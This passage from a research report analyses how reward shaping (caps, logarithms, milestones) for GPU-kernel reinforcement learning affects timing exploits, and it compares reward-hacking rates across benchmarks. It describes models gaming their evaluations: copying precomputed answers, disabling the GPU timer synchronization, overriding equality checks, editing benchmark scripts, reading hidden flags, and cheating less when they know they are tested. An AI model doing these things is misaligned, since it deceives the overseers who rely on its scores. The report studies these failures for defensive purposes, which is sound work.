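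Volta also treats numbers as exact, as *LARK* (2026) points out. In exact arithmetic, a kernel that uses 16-bit numbers is equivalent to one that uses 32-bit numbers, so a Volta proof would not rule out the most common exploit in SOL-ExecBench. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) accounts for rounding, and found faulty kernels that had passed both ordinary tests and proofs in exact arithmetic. Its proofs cover basic neural-network operations and depend on explicit assumptions.

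LARK also addresses the risk that a model might prove the wrong statement. The task fixes the theorem before anyone has seen the kernel, and the proof checker Lean verifies every proof, so a mistake by the model can only make the proof fail. This works for kernels because a few lines of PyTorch define what the kernel has to compute. A library such as Pydantic has no comparable definition of everything its users rely on. A proof about the function being timed would not have protected the pickle feature unless someone had thought to include it in the theorem.

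## What capping, compressing or grading the speedup changes

A trainer can keep measuring runtime but change how much reward a given speedup earns. The harness can base the reward on a capped version of the speedup s, its logarithm, or one of a few fixed grades, rather than on s itself. These transformations limit how strongly a false speedup influences training. They don't make the measurement more accurate, so the harness still accepts the same exploits.

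The table gives the advantages for the earlier eight-kernel group under five transformations that developers have used, each explained below. The group contains two incorrect kernels, five correct kernels with genuine speedups from 1.0 to 1.5, and an exploit with a false speedup of 18. Every row except pass/fail uses the false speedup, and all rows divide by the group's standard deviation to make them comparable, though some of the systems skip this step. The last column gives the exploit's share of the group's total positive advantage.

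| Reward | Incorrect | Honest, 1.0× | Honest, 1.5× | Exploit | Exploit's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw speedup | −0.53 | −0.35 | −0.27 | +2.63 | 100% |
| Capped at 3 (Dr. Kernel, simplified) | −1.29 | −0.16 | +0.41 | +2.11 | 76% |
| Clipped at ±1.5 after normalization (CUDA-L1) | −0.53 | −0.35 | −0.27 | +1.50 | 100% |
| Clipped logarithm | −1.24 | −0.10 | +0.24 | +2.20 | 84% |
| Squared logarithm, capped (AMDKernelVault) | −1.32 | +0.05 | +0.22 | +2.10 | 80% |
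| Milestones (CUDA Agent) | −1.60 | −0.44 | +0.73 | +0.73 | 20% |
| Pass/fail | −1.73 | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 | 17% |

### Capping before or after normalization

The simplest transformation replaces s with min(s, 3), as in Dr. Kernel. This lowers the group's mean reward from 3.01 to 1.14, so the honest 1.5× kernel is above average and training reinforces it. Any cap c under 5.9 would also keep the mean below 1.5, because the other seven rewards sum to 6.1 and the mean is (6.1 + c)/8.

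The actual Dr. Kernel reward of Liu and colleagues adds 1 for correctness to the capped speedup and uses a leave-one-out baseline without division. For a single turn, that gives the 1.5× kernel an advantage of +0.70 and the exploit +2.41. Without the cap, the 1.5× kernel would get −1.44. They chose a cap of 3 partly because current models rarely exceed it on these tasks. On the second of KernelBench's three levels, only 2.1% of the kernels from their 14-billion-parameter model ran at least twice as fast as the reference, so the cap took little reward away from legitimate kernels.

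A cap protects honest kernels only while exploits are rare. If exploits replaced the two slowest honest kernels in the example, three of the eight rewards would equal 3 and the mean would rise to 1.63, so training would again make the 1.5× kernel less likely.

For CUDA-L1, Li and colleagues clip the reward only after normalizing it. They subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation, then clip the result to between −1.5 and 1.5. This lowers the exploit's advantage from 2.63 to 1.5 but doesn't change the other kernels' advantages. The exploit's extreme reward has already raised the mean and standard deviation used to calculate them, so the exploit is still the only program that training makes more likely.

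They say they chose 1.5 because a speedup of 1.5 over PyTorch is already a significant improvement. But the clip is set at 1.5 standard deviations, not at a speedup of 1.5. In the example, the limit corresponds to a measured speedup of 11.5. If the timer had measured the exploit correctly, the limit would correspond to a speedup of 1.69, and the clip would affect only the incorrect kernels.

The paper also leaves unclear whether GRPO's usual normalization comes before the clip or as a second step after it. If the trainer normalizes the clipped values again, the exploit's advantage returns to 2.62 and the clip has almost no effect.

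### Compressing the scale

A logarithm keeps the order of the speedups but shrinks the large ones. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* uses

R = clip(log₂ s, −0.5, 4)

for correct programs, so each doubling of speed adds 1 until the reward stops rising at a speedup of 16. A program with wrong outputs gets a penalty of up to 2, depending on how many tests it fails, and one that doesn't compile gets −3.

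The penalties are essential because a correct kernel running at the reference speed gets log₂ 1 = 0. If incorrect programs also got 0, they would score the same as that kernel and higher than a slower correct one. The honest 1.5× kernel in the example would also fall back below zero, to −0.07. With a penalty of 2 for each incorrect kernel, it gets +0.24.

The logarithm also makes the reward distribution no longer heavy-tailed. If the probability of a false speedup above s shrinks as 1/s, the probability that its base-2 logarithm exceeds x shrinks exponentially, as 1/2ˣ. A ceiling is still useful. In the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, the factor exp(R/β) becomes s raised to the power 1.44/β. With a 1/s tail, its average is finite only if β is above 1.44, far higher than developers normally use. This system has no KL penalty, so it relies on the clip.

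The reward has two further terms. One subtracts half the runtime's coefficient of variation (its standard deviation divided by its mean) over five runs. This penalizes unstable timings, but not an exploit that distorts every run by the same amount. The other term comes from a small neural network that scores features of the source code, such as how the threads access memory. A kernel cannot raise that score by interfering with the clock, but it might by imitating the features of fast code. Removing this term lowered the average speedup on KernelBench from 6.41 to 4.3, but both versions used the clipped logarithm, so the comparison doesn't measure the logarithm's effect.

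*AMDKernelVault* instead squares the logarithm of the speedup. A program earns 0.4 for compiling, another 1.0 for passing the output check, and, if its speedup s is at least 1, a bonus of 0.375 × (log₂ s)², capped at 1.5. Without the restriction to speedups of at least 1, a kernel four times slower than the reference would earn the full bonus, because squaring removes the logarithm's negative sign.

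The square makes the bonus nearly flat around the reference speed. A timing error that makes a kernel appear 5% faster adds only 0.002 to its reward, but a real 10% improvement adds only about 0.007. The bonus rises most steeply near a speedup of 2.7 and stops rising at 4. In the example, the five honest kernels therefore get very similar rewards, and the exploit gets almost twice as much. All five honest kernels are still above the mean, mainly because they get 1.0 for correctness and the incorrect kernels don't.

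### Paying for milestones

Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CUDA Agent*, replaced the speedup with four grades. They compare a kernel with two baselines. One is ordinary PyTorch, which runs the operations one at a time, and the other is torch.compile, PyTorch's own compiler, which speeds up programs automatically, partly by merging operations. The rewards are

- −1 for a program that fails the output check,
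- 1 for a correct program that meets neither of the conditions below,
- 2 for one that takes over 5% less time than ordinary PyTorch,
- 3 for one that takes over 5% less time than both baselines.

If torch.compile also takes 2 milliseconds on the matrix task, the kernels at 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5 all earn the top grade of 3, and so does the exploit. The exploit's advantage drops to +0.73, the same as theirs. Of the transformations in the table, this one comes closest to the pass/fail result, because honest kernels can reach the top grade.

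Honest kernels may not reach the top grade on a task where torch.compile is faster. If torch.compile takes 1.4 milliseconds, even the 1.5× kernel misses the top grade, because it saves only 4.8% of that time. The exploit is then the only kernel with the top grade and gets +1.26, while the four fastest honest kernels get +0.54. Training still reinforces those four, which it doesn't do when the reward is the raw speedup.

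Milestones also increase the reward for small exploits. A false gain of 6% over both baselines raises a kernel's grade from 1 to 3, while the raw speedup would rise by only 0.06. Timing noise doesn't change the grade of a kernel far from a threshold, but a reading that is slightly too fast can add a full grade to a kernel just below the threshold.

The reward for failure affects how often a shortcut must pass to be worth taking. The earlier calculation assumed a reward of 0 for failure and gave a break-even pass rate of 8% for a shortcut measured at 18× against a reliable 1.5× kernel. A reward of −1 raises that rate to 13%. The clipped logarithm, with its penalty of 2, raises it to 43%, and the AMDKernelVault reward raises it to 45%. Under the milestones, a shortcut never beats a reliable kernel that earns 3, and it must pass more than 75% of the time to beat one that earns 2.

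### Milestones against raw speedup

Dai and colleagues tested their reward by training a second version of the agent on the raw speedup over torch.compile, again with −1 for failure. The base model was Seed1.6, a ByteDance model with 230 billion parameters, and the training set had 6,000 synthetic tasks. The agent could compile, test and time its code over many turns, and the evaluation counted its fastest correct kernel for each KernelBench task.

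| Training reward | Correct | Faster than torch.compile | Mean speedup over torch.compile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 74.0% | 27.2% | 0.69× |
| Raw speedup | 96.8% | 60.4% | 1.25× |
| Milestones | 98.8% | 96.8% | 2.11× |

The means are geometric, which limits the influence of a few very large speedups, and cover only correct kernels. Both rewards produced mostly correct code, but the milestone reward produced much faster code. Dai and colleagues attribute the difference to outliers in the raw speedup and to its bias towards tasks where a large speedup is easy.

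The share of kernels faster than torch.compile is close to what the top grade rewards, so the milestones had an advantage on that measure. The mean speedup is better evidence because the top grade requires saving only 5% of the runtime, and the agent saved far more than that for no extra reward.

Dai and colleagues did not count exploits under either reward, so this experiment shows better optimization but not whether it reduced exploits. In both versions, the agent could not modify the test and timing scripts, and the harness blocked PyTorch's ready-made functions. The researchers had also removed tasks whose correct outputs hardly change with the input, which would exclude cases like the large softmax discussed earlier. The raw-speedup agent probably didn't learn to get many huge false speedups past the harness, since these would have raised its average. If a tenth of its kernels had measured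 18× instead of matching torch.compile, they alone would have multiplied the geometric mean by 1.34.

The algorithm may explain part of the result. Dai and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second model, the critic, to predict the reward. PPO calculates the advantage by comparing the outcome with the critic's prediction, while GRPO compares it with a group average. A critic trained on squared errors has difficulty with rewards that are occasionally very large, so a bounded reward may help PPO more than it would help GRPO.

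### Evidence from learned reward models

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, found this pattern in chat models. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model with PPO on scores from a learned reward model, and had another language model judge whether its answers were better than those it gave before this training. With unmodified scores, the reward kept rising while the judged quality collapsed. Capping the scores reduced the collapse, and a lower cap helped more.

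Clipping the scores to within one standard deviation of their running mean did not help. After one pass through the data, the model trained this way had a length-adjusted win rate of 0% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of user instructions. Training on the unmodified scores gave a win rate of 0.1%. Clipping probably failed because the limits rise along with the scores, so they never stop the model from pushing the scores higher. Rescaling the scores to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest so far, gave a win rate of 67%. CUDA-L1's clip also depends on the mean and standard deviation of the rewards, but it limits the final value to a fixed range, so this result doesn't directly apply to it.

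The best method in the comparison had a win rate of 71%. It subtracts the score of a reference answer and applies a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that levels off at 0 and 1. Fu and colleagues conclude that a reward should be bounded and should rise quickly at first, then level off. AMDKernelVault's bonus is bounded, but it doesn't rise quickly at first, because it is flattest where most honest kernels start. In the eight-kernel example, applying the sigmoid to s − 1 gives the honest 1.5× kernel +0.39 and the exploit +2.15, close to the result of the cap at 3.

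Fu and colleagues found that bounding rewards helped less with GRPO, which has no critic. This fits their view that bounded rewards help mainly by stabilizing the critic. One of their four base models did not collapse even without reward shaping. Their scores came from neural networks rather than measured run times, so the effects may differ considerably in size for kernels.

In its sensitivity analysis of kernel training with GRPO, AMDKernelVault rates the effect of the cap's exact value as low, as one would expect when few kernels come near it. It rates removing the division by the standard deviation as critical, because that division made training unstable when the rewards in a group were nearly equal. These ratings are qualitative and don't show how much damage an exploit would have done without the cap.

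### Why Dr. Kernel still needed an exploit check

A capped exploit can still have the highest reward in its group, so Liu and colleagues combined their cap with the check for programs that never run a Triton kernel. One of their example programs defines a Triton kernel but never calls it. It appears very fast because it skips the real computation when PyTorch is in training mode, which is the default.

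The harness runs every program in both training and evaluation mode. During training with this check, the share of exploits fell from about 20% to 3% on KernelBench's second level. On the first level, the trained model produced exploits 1.7% of the time, compared with about 10% for AutoTriton, an earlier model that other researchers trained only for correctness. These figures include only the kind of exploit that the check can detect, and a program that runs a trivial Triton kernel still passes.

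### Lazy optimization

The check left another problem, which Liu and colleagues call lazy optimization. During training, the share of kernels that were correct and at least as fast as the reference rose steadily, but the share that were at least 1.2 times as fast stopped rising after about 100 steps. The model had learned to replace a minor operation and leave the rest to PyTorch. In one case, the kernel it wrote accounted for 0.014% of the GPU time. Such a program achieves almost nothing, but it isn't an exploit in the sense used here, because it is correct and contains a working kernel.

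Under this reward, a lazy kernel that only matches the reference speed is a safe choice. It earns 2 (1 for correctness and 1 for the speedup), while a correct kernel with a real speedup of 1.2 earns 2.2. The faster kernel is therefore worth attempting only if it passes at least 91% of the time. If the reward were the raw speedup alone, 83% would be enough. Under AMDKernelVault's reward, where a speedup of 1.2 adds only 0.026, it would have to pass 97% of the time, assuming that it always compiles. Rewards that give correct kernels more similar scores discourage a model from risking a failure for a modest gain.

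The cap is an unlikely cause, since it doesn't change any reward below a speedup of 3. Liu and colleagues first suspected unstable training, caused by small differences between the software that generates the programs and the software that updates the model. Discarding the samples most affected by these differences made training more stable but did little to raise the share of kernels that reached a 1.2× speedup.

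They then added a bonus equal to the share of the total GPU time spent in the kernels the model had written. If these kernels take time g and the remaining operations take time o, the bonus is g/(o + g). One might expect this to reward slow kernels, which take up a larger share of the time. But the sum of the speedup and the bonus is

t_ref/(o + g) + g/(o + g) = (t_ref + g)/(o + g)

which falls as g rises, provided that the remaining operations take less time than the whole reference. Slowing a kernel down therefore never pays under this reward.

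Liu and colleagues also discarded most samples in which the model's own kernels accounted for less than about a third of the run time. With both changes, the share of kernels reaching a 1.2× speedup rose substantially. The filter lacks the protection of the first change because a slower kernel is more likely to pass it, though that kernel still earns a lower reward.

CUDA Agent's choice of baseline probably prevented lazy optimization, even though milestones reward a kernel just over the threshold as much as one ten times faster. Replacing one minor operation may be enough to match ordinary PyTorch, but it rarely beats torch.compile. When Liu and colleagues measured their 14-billion-parameter model against torch.compile instead of ordinary PyTorch, the share of kernels at least as fast as the baseline fell from 49% to 24% on the second level.

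### The cost for large real speedups

Any ceiling stops rewarding real improvements above it. Two of AMDKernelVault's examples, with speedups of 5.18 and 9.13, earned the same maximum reward of 2.9. Few kernels lose reward this way at present, as three quarters of CUDA-L1's final speedups were no higher than about 2.25. But the loss falls on the most valuable discoveries, and it will grow as models improve.

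*MaxCode* (Ou, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) is designed to pursue such discoveries. It treats code optimization as a search for the single best program, so it values a sequence of attempts by the highest reward instead of the sum. The model's prompt includes the best result so far and a critique from a second language model. Adding these to an existing search method raised the median of the best speedups from 2.49 to 3.17 on KernelBench's first level and from 1.45 to 1.61 on the second.

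Rewarding the best result over many attempts favours risky strategies. Suppose one strategy always gives a speedup of 1.5, and another gives 18 once in a hundred attempts and 1 otherwise. The first has the higher average, 1.5 against 1.17, but over 64 attempts the expected best result is 1.5 for the first and 9.1 for the second. If the 18 is a real discovery, the risky strategy is worth pursuing. If it comes from an exploit, 47% of such 64-attempt searches will return that exploit.

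An uncapped score is less dangerous in a search than in training. Ou and colleagues don't update the weights of the model that writes the code, so an exploit cannot spread through training, and a developer has only one final program per task to inspect instead of every sample that contributes to an update. But when they trained a separate model to predict which attempts were promising, they sorted the speedups into five categories because the raw values varied too much.

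### Hardware limits as a ceiling

Developers chose the ceilings described so far. The hardware sets a ceiling that doesn't depend on what current models can do, because no kernel can finish before the chip has read its inputs and done the necessary arithmetic. If t_min is this minimum time and t is the kernel's running time, the ratio t_min/t is 1 for a perfect kernel and lower for all others. Dividing KBench's raw rates by the chip's peak rate would give the same kind of scale.

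Such a score lets the harness reject any reading above 1 as impossible, but it does little to stop exploits that score below 1. For the matrix task, with the earlier figure of 0.08 milliseconds as t_min, the score is the speedup divided by 25, and dividing every reward in a group by the same number doesn't change the normalized advantages.

A score based on the time saved works better. A correct kernel could earn

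R = 1 + (t_ref − t)/(t_ref − t_min)

so that it gets 1 for matching the reference and 2 for reaching the hardware limit. (Very slow correct kernels would need a minimum reward, or they could score below incorrect ones.) In the example, this gives the honest 1.5× kernel +0.58 and the exploit +1.59. A cap at 3 with the same reward of 1 for correctness gives +0.49 and +1.70, so the improvement is modest. The main benefit is that the score keeps rising all the way to the hardware limit, although each further doubling of speed adds less than the one before.

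Calculating t_min is difficult. The figure of 0.08 milliseconds counts only memory traffic. The matrix product also needs about 17 billion multiplications and additions, and an H100 can do at most 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.26 milliseconds. This would limit genuine speedups to about 8 and show that the measured speedup of 18 is false. But the chip's specialized matrix units are several times faster at reduced precision, and if the task allows them, memory becomes the limit again. The maximum genuine speedup therefore depends on which numerical precision counts as correct.

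The limit also depends on which work is necessary. A limit calculated from the reference's operations would have rejected CUDA-L1's genuine 64-fold speedup as impossibly fast, because that kernel skipped most of those operations. Someone has to estimate the minimum work each task requires, and a new algorithm may later show that the estimate was too high.

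## Do speed-scored tasks attract more exploits than pass/fail tasks?

If the arguments so far are right, a speed score gives a model more ways to cheat than a pass/fail score, and more to gain from cheating. Several groups have counted how often models cheat, mostly by giving already trained models a set of tasks and inspecting the runs. These tests don't train the models further, so the counts show only how readily models find and use exploits.

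### METR's comparison

The closest early comparison comes from METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do on their own. In June 2025, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* reported how often OpenAI's reasoning model o3 raised its score through exploits, a practice known as reward hacking, on two sets of tasks. HCAST is a broad set of software tasks, many scored pass/fail and none with a score above 1. RE-Bench consists of AI research tasks with graded scores. METR found exploits in 0.7% of o3's HCAST runs and about 30% of its RE-Bench runs, a rate more than 43 times as high.

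On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually used an exploit in every run. The task is to shorten the runtime of a script that fine-tunes a language model. The score is the logarithm of the runtime in seconds, where lower is better, so it can improve without limit as the runtime approaches zero. A result counts only if the trained weights are close to those of a reference model. The simplest exploit is to copy the reference weights and skip the training. In an independent reproduction on a ported version of the task, a language model judged all ten of o3's runs to be exploits.

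Asking o3 not to cheat made little difference. METR added different instructions to the prompt for this task and counted how often o3 planned an exploit in its first response, with 20 runs per version (results reprinted in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, 2026). The rate was 80% with the original prompt, 80% with a request not to cheat, and 95% with a request to use only methods the designer probably intended. Two other versions lowered it to 70%, a difference of two runs. A warning that cheating would lead to disqualification worked better in the reproduction, where three of ten runs were exploits.

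METR's examples show that o3 cheated on output checks as well as timing. When asked to write a fast Triton kernel, it wrote a program that searched the running Python code for the correct answer, which the scoring code had already computed, and returned that. The program also disabled the command that makes the timer wait for the GPU to finish. Returning the copied answer would have earned full marks under a pass/fail score too, whereas disabling the command helps only if someone measures the time. In another case, o3 changed PyTorch's equality operator so that any comparison with its output reported a match. On a competition-problem task that doesn't score speed, it replaced the evaluator with one that always returned a perfect score.

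People took the same tests with a financial incentive to score well, and METR knows of only one who cheated in a comparable way, though a few failed to start their clocks on time. So an incentive to score well doesn't produce exploits by itself. METR thinks o3 learned to exploit tasks during training, on tasks that probably resembled these.

### Other explanations for the gap

METR's explanations for the difference between the two sets don't include speed. On RE-Bench, o3 could read the entire scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have given o3 the idea of doing so. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR used different scaffolding, the software through which a model runs commands and sees the results. The RE-Bench rate also covers tasks that aren't scored on speed, such as the one with competition problems.

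METR also searched for exploits differently on the two benchmarks. On RE-Bench, it inspected runs with unusually high scores, then read every run of the three kinds of task where it had found exploits. On HCAST, it had another language model flag suspicious runs and checked those by hand. A less sensitive search on HCAST could explain part of the gap, but probably not much of it. METR compared the two methods on RE-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Inspecting high scores found three exploits and the language model found four. Two were found by both methods, so there were five in total. To account for the whole 43-fold difference, the language model would have had to miss about 98% of the exploits on HCAST, after finding four of the five here. Five is a small sample, though, and both methods may have missed others.

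### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared performance tasks with other tasks under more uniform conditions. Thirteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek worked in the same sandbox, with the same tools and a 15-minute limit per task. A grader outside the sandbox recomputed the results to decide whether each run succeeded. Separately, a fixed set of rules searched the log of commands and file accesses for exploits. A manual check of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs found three that were wrongly flagged and no missed exploits.

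The benchmark contains shortcuts that a model can use, as many public benchmarks do. In one task, the model has to find certain identifiers in a 50-megabyte log. Solving it as intended takes about eight tool calls. In one run, o3 listed the directory, found a file containing the grader's answers, and copied them in two calls. The answers were correct, so the run counted as both a success and an exploit.

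Overall exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The table breaks these rates down by the benchmark's four task families, and its averages weight the 13 models equally.

| Task family | Average of 13 models | o3 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance optimization | 5.4% | 14.5% | 15.8% |
| Log forensics | 5.1% | 13.2% | 14.0% |
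| Multi-file reconstruction | 4.0% | 10.2% | 13.5% |
| Data pipeline | 3.1% | 7.5% | 12.1% |

Performance optimization has the highest rate, about a third above the average of the other three families, but log forensics is almost level with it, and four of the models cheated slightly more often there. The samples are also small. Each model made only 60 to 70 scored runs per family, so the smallest possible rate above zero should be about 1.5%, yet the paper lists family rates as low as 0.3%. These figures can't be simple shares of the runs, and the paper doesn't explain how they were calculated. A gap of one or two percentage points between families is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

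Thaman grades every task pass/fail, so the comparison also doesn't test an open-ended speed score. In the performance family, the optimized program has to pass hidden tests and reach a speed threshold, and extra speed earns nothing more. In other steps, the model only has to find the slowest part of a program or stay within a memory limit. The result suggests that optimization tasks attract slightly more exploits than other work when the score has a ceiling, but it doesn't show what would happen without one.

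One of Thaman's examples shows how a speed threshold can make tampering attractive. The task is to make a matrix multiplication program four times as fast. The agent makes only a superficial change to the program and instead edits the benchmark script, cutting the timed repetitions from ten to two and adding 50 milliseconds to the baseline. The script then reports a speedup of 5.1, and Thaman attributes 4.7 of this to the edits. If the effects of the edits and the program change multiply, the program itself became about 9% faster.

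This exploit raises the ratio t_ref / t by increasing t_ref, whereas the exploits described earlier reduce the measured time t. Adding 50 milliseconds to t_ref would raise the ratio 4.7-fold if the original program took about 13.5 milliseconds. Thaman calls the example a synthetic reconstruction of a recurring pattern, so the numbers don't come from a single recorded run. To prevent this exploit, the performance family counts only times that the external grader measures.

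Two of Thaman's other experiments are relevant to METR's explanations. In harder versions of the tasks, with more data and tighter limits but the same shortcuts, o3's exploit rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6%, and the other 12 models' rates also rose. In a hardened environment, with the grader protected and files containing hints removed, the average rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate hardly changed. Harder tasks therefore raised o3's rate 1.7-fold, and the unprotected environment raised the average rate about 8-fold. If both effects applied to METR's tasks and multiplied, they would explain a 14-fold difference and leave a factor of about three for everything else, including speed scoring. This is a rough estimate, because the two benchmarks differ in many ways.

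Reinforcement learning seems to matter more than the type of task. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share a base model, but DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from that base, while V3's later training relied mainly on worked examples. R1-Zero's exploit rate was higher than V3's in all four task families, by 15.1 percentage points on the performance tasks and by 11.7 to 13.2 points on the other three.

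### Extreme speedups in PERFOPT-Bench

*PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives agents correct but slow programs to optimize and grades them mainly with an open-ended speed score. The researchers tested seven combinations of a language model and an agent program on 12 tasks. After the first round, a few combinations had speedups far above anything the researchers could later verify, so they read the records of those runs.

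Some of the large speedups came from exploits. In a representative case, the agent studied how the validator ran the program and rewrote the program to fit regularities in the test procedure, without changing the final test code. The rewritten program ran very fast under test and passed the hidden correctness tests, but the improvement depended on the evaluator. On a task that involved solving sparse systems of equations, agents using GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6 independently found the same shortcut for producing the expected answers.

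Cui and colleagues report no exploit rate. They audited mainly the extreme cases and describe their findings as qualitative, so the study shows that exploits occur under an open-ended speed score but not that they are more common than under pass/fail scoring. They found the most shortcuts with GPT-5.5 and none in the GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro runs they examined.

The audit also shows why speed exploits are hard to count. Human engineers routinely measure a typical workload and tailor a program to it, which is legitimate if the program will run on such data. Cui and colleagues propose replacing the test data with equivalent data and checking whether most of the speedup survives, though someone still has to decide which data counts as equivalent. By this standard, a program is an exploit if it relies on a property of the test set rather than a property of all realistic inputs.

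### Exploits of pass/fail tasks

Models also cheat often on pass/fail tasks. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gave 22 models 23 security tasks in which they had to break into a system and find a hidden string, called a flag. A submitted flag is either right or wrong. With the ordinary prompt, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. Models searched the internet for published solutions or read the flag from the evaluation software's files. They passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly.

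An earlier audit that Kouremetis cites found cheating in only 3.4% of successful runs. Both audits covered pass/fail security tasks, so the elevenfold difference between them must come from the models, the environment or the way the auditors searched. This is another reason for caution about METR's 43-fold gap. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute also tested five models on find-the-flag tasks. All five tried to cheat, and GPT-5.4 had a rate of 14.1%.

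Visible tests alone can lead to exploits. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked in teams with a shared record of submissions. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of the agents cheated in the first round, before there was anything in the record to copy.

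Once agents had seen a teammate's accepted exploit, 94% of them cheated. Most copied an exploit even when it was labeled as rejected. On a new problem with an empty record, agents that had seen an accepted exploit cheated at a rate of 70%, compared with 32% for agents that had not. This suggests that a stored exploit could also spread under a pass/fail score in a system like CUDA-L1, which shows the model earlier programs as examples.

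Two benchmarks focus on exploits of ordinary coding tests. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) places programming problems from LiveCodeBench in an environment where an agent can easily edit the test files or hard-code the expected answers. ImpossibleBench, as Thaman describes it, uses tests that are deliberately impossible to pass honestly, so every pass is an exploit. It therefore measures what models do when an exploit is the only way to earn a reward, which is when pass/fail training reinforces exploits most strongly.

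The table puts the main rates side by side, including the result for GSO, the software optimization benchmark discussed earlier.

| Tasks | Score | Models | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCAST (METR) | capped at 1, often pass/fail | o3 | 0.7% of runs |
| RE-Bench (METR) | graded, speed on some tasks | o3 | about 30% of runs |
| RE-Bench fine-tuning task (METR) | speed | o3 | all runs |
| GSO (Shetty and Jain) | speed threshold | several | about 30% of attempts |
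| Performance family (Thaman) | pass/fail, with speed thresholds | 13 | 5.4% |
| Other three families (Thaman) | pass/fail | 13 | 4.1% |
| Find-the-flag tasks (Kouremetis) | pass/fail | 22 | 37.1% of passes |
| Team tasks with visible tests (Vaid) | pass/fail | 6 | 33% of agents |

A speed task has the highest exploit rate and a set with many pass/fail tasks has the lowest, but the ranges for the two kinds of task overlap widely. The studies also used different models and defined cheating differently. To answer the question, a study would need to give the same models the same tasks and change only the scoring, and none of these did. KernelBench would suit that experiment well because its harness can already report either correctness alone or speedup.

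Such an experiment might find the largest difference on easy tasks. In Thaman's benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated on the standard versions but cheated in 1.8% and 1.2% of runs on the harder ones. These increases are too small to be statistically reliable on their own, but every other model showed the same pattern. An exploit adds nothing when an honest solution already gets full marks. An open-ended speed score has no maximum, so the incentive to cheat should remain however easy the task is.

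### Implausible scores as evidence of exploits

One clear advantage of speed scores over pass/fail scores is that they can make a successful exploit easier to spot. METR could start its search on RE-Bench with the highest scores because exploits tend to produce them. This didn't work on HCAST, where an exploit and a legitimate solution can both score 1. Similarly, the faulty softmax kernel measured at 283 aroused suspicion, while the one measured at 1.74 looked like a good result.

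When METR read every run of the affected tasks, it found far more exploits than it could have found from high scores alone, because many attempts had failed. An exploit that produces a modest speedup can also be hard to distinguish from good honest results. On PERFOPT-Bench, verified speedups reached 23.5, so a false speedup of 18 would not look unusual, although it would stand out on a KernelBench task where honest kernels reach 1.5. GSO and SWE-fficiency provide a better reference point, the human expert's speedup on the same task. A result many times better than the expert's is worth inspecting, whatever the speedup itself.

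Capping the speedup removes some of this evidence. With a cap at 3, a false speedup of 283 and a genuine one of 3.2 both appear as 3. The developer can keep the evidence by storing the original measurement and capping only the reward. A harness with a pass/fail reward can collect the same evidence by timing every program. The advantage therefore comes from measuring the runtime, whether or not the reward depends on it.

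Using the evidence to reject programs automatically can encourage exploits that avoid rejection. Suppose the harness gives no reward for speedups above the hardware limit of 25 on the matrix task. An exploit that reports a speedup of 24 would then earn more than any other program, so training would favour exploits that stay just below the limit. METR similarly warns that penalizing whatever a monitor detects could teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. It suggests using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring code, then fixing them.

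Other kinds of detector work better on clear cases than on ambiguous ones. Gabor and colleagues compared language-model judges, hidden tests and a check for edited test files on EvilGenie. The judges were highly effective when the cheating was unambiguous, and hidden tests added little. Editing a test file is usually unambiguous cheating, but tailoring a program to its workload is often harder to judge, so Cui and colleagues combined automatic screening with expert judgement. Exploit counts are therefore likely to depend more on who does the counting for speed tasks than for pass/fail tasks.

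### Models in late 2026

Most of the rates above come from older models. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to report how often agents running on 20 models cheated in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

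The best current models thus rarely cheat in this test, but the improvement has been neither steady nor universal. Earlier in 2026, METR found that another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cheated on software tests more than any model before it (The Decoder, *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*). Gray Swan's test also has wide margins of error, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5.

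Gray Swan's test provides little evidence about speed scores in particular, because its scenarios are ordinary tasks and it also counts behavior other than attacks on the scoring. In one example Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of compiled files deleted a large file that another team was still using.

Low rates may also partly reflect a model's ability to recognize a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher peralice placed Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a statement that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same statement, the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. If a model behaves better when it knows it is being watched for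 exploits, its rate in a published test may understate how often it would cheat elsewhere.

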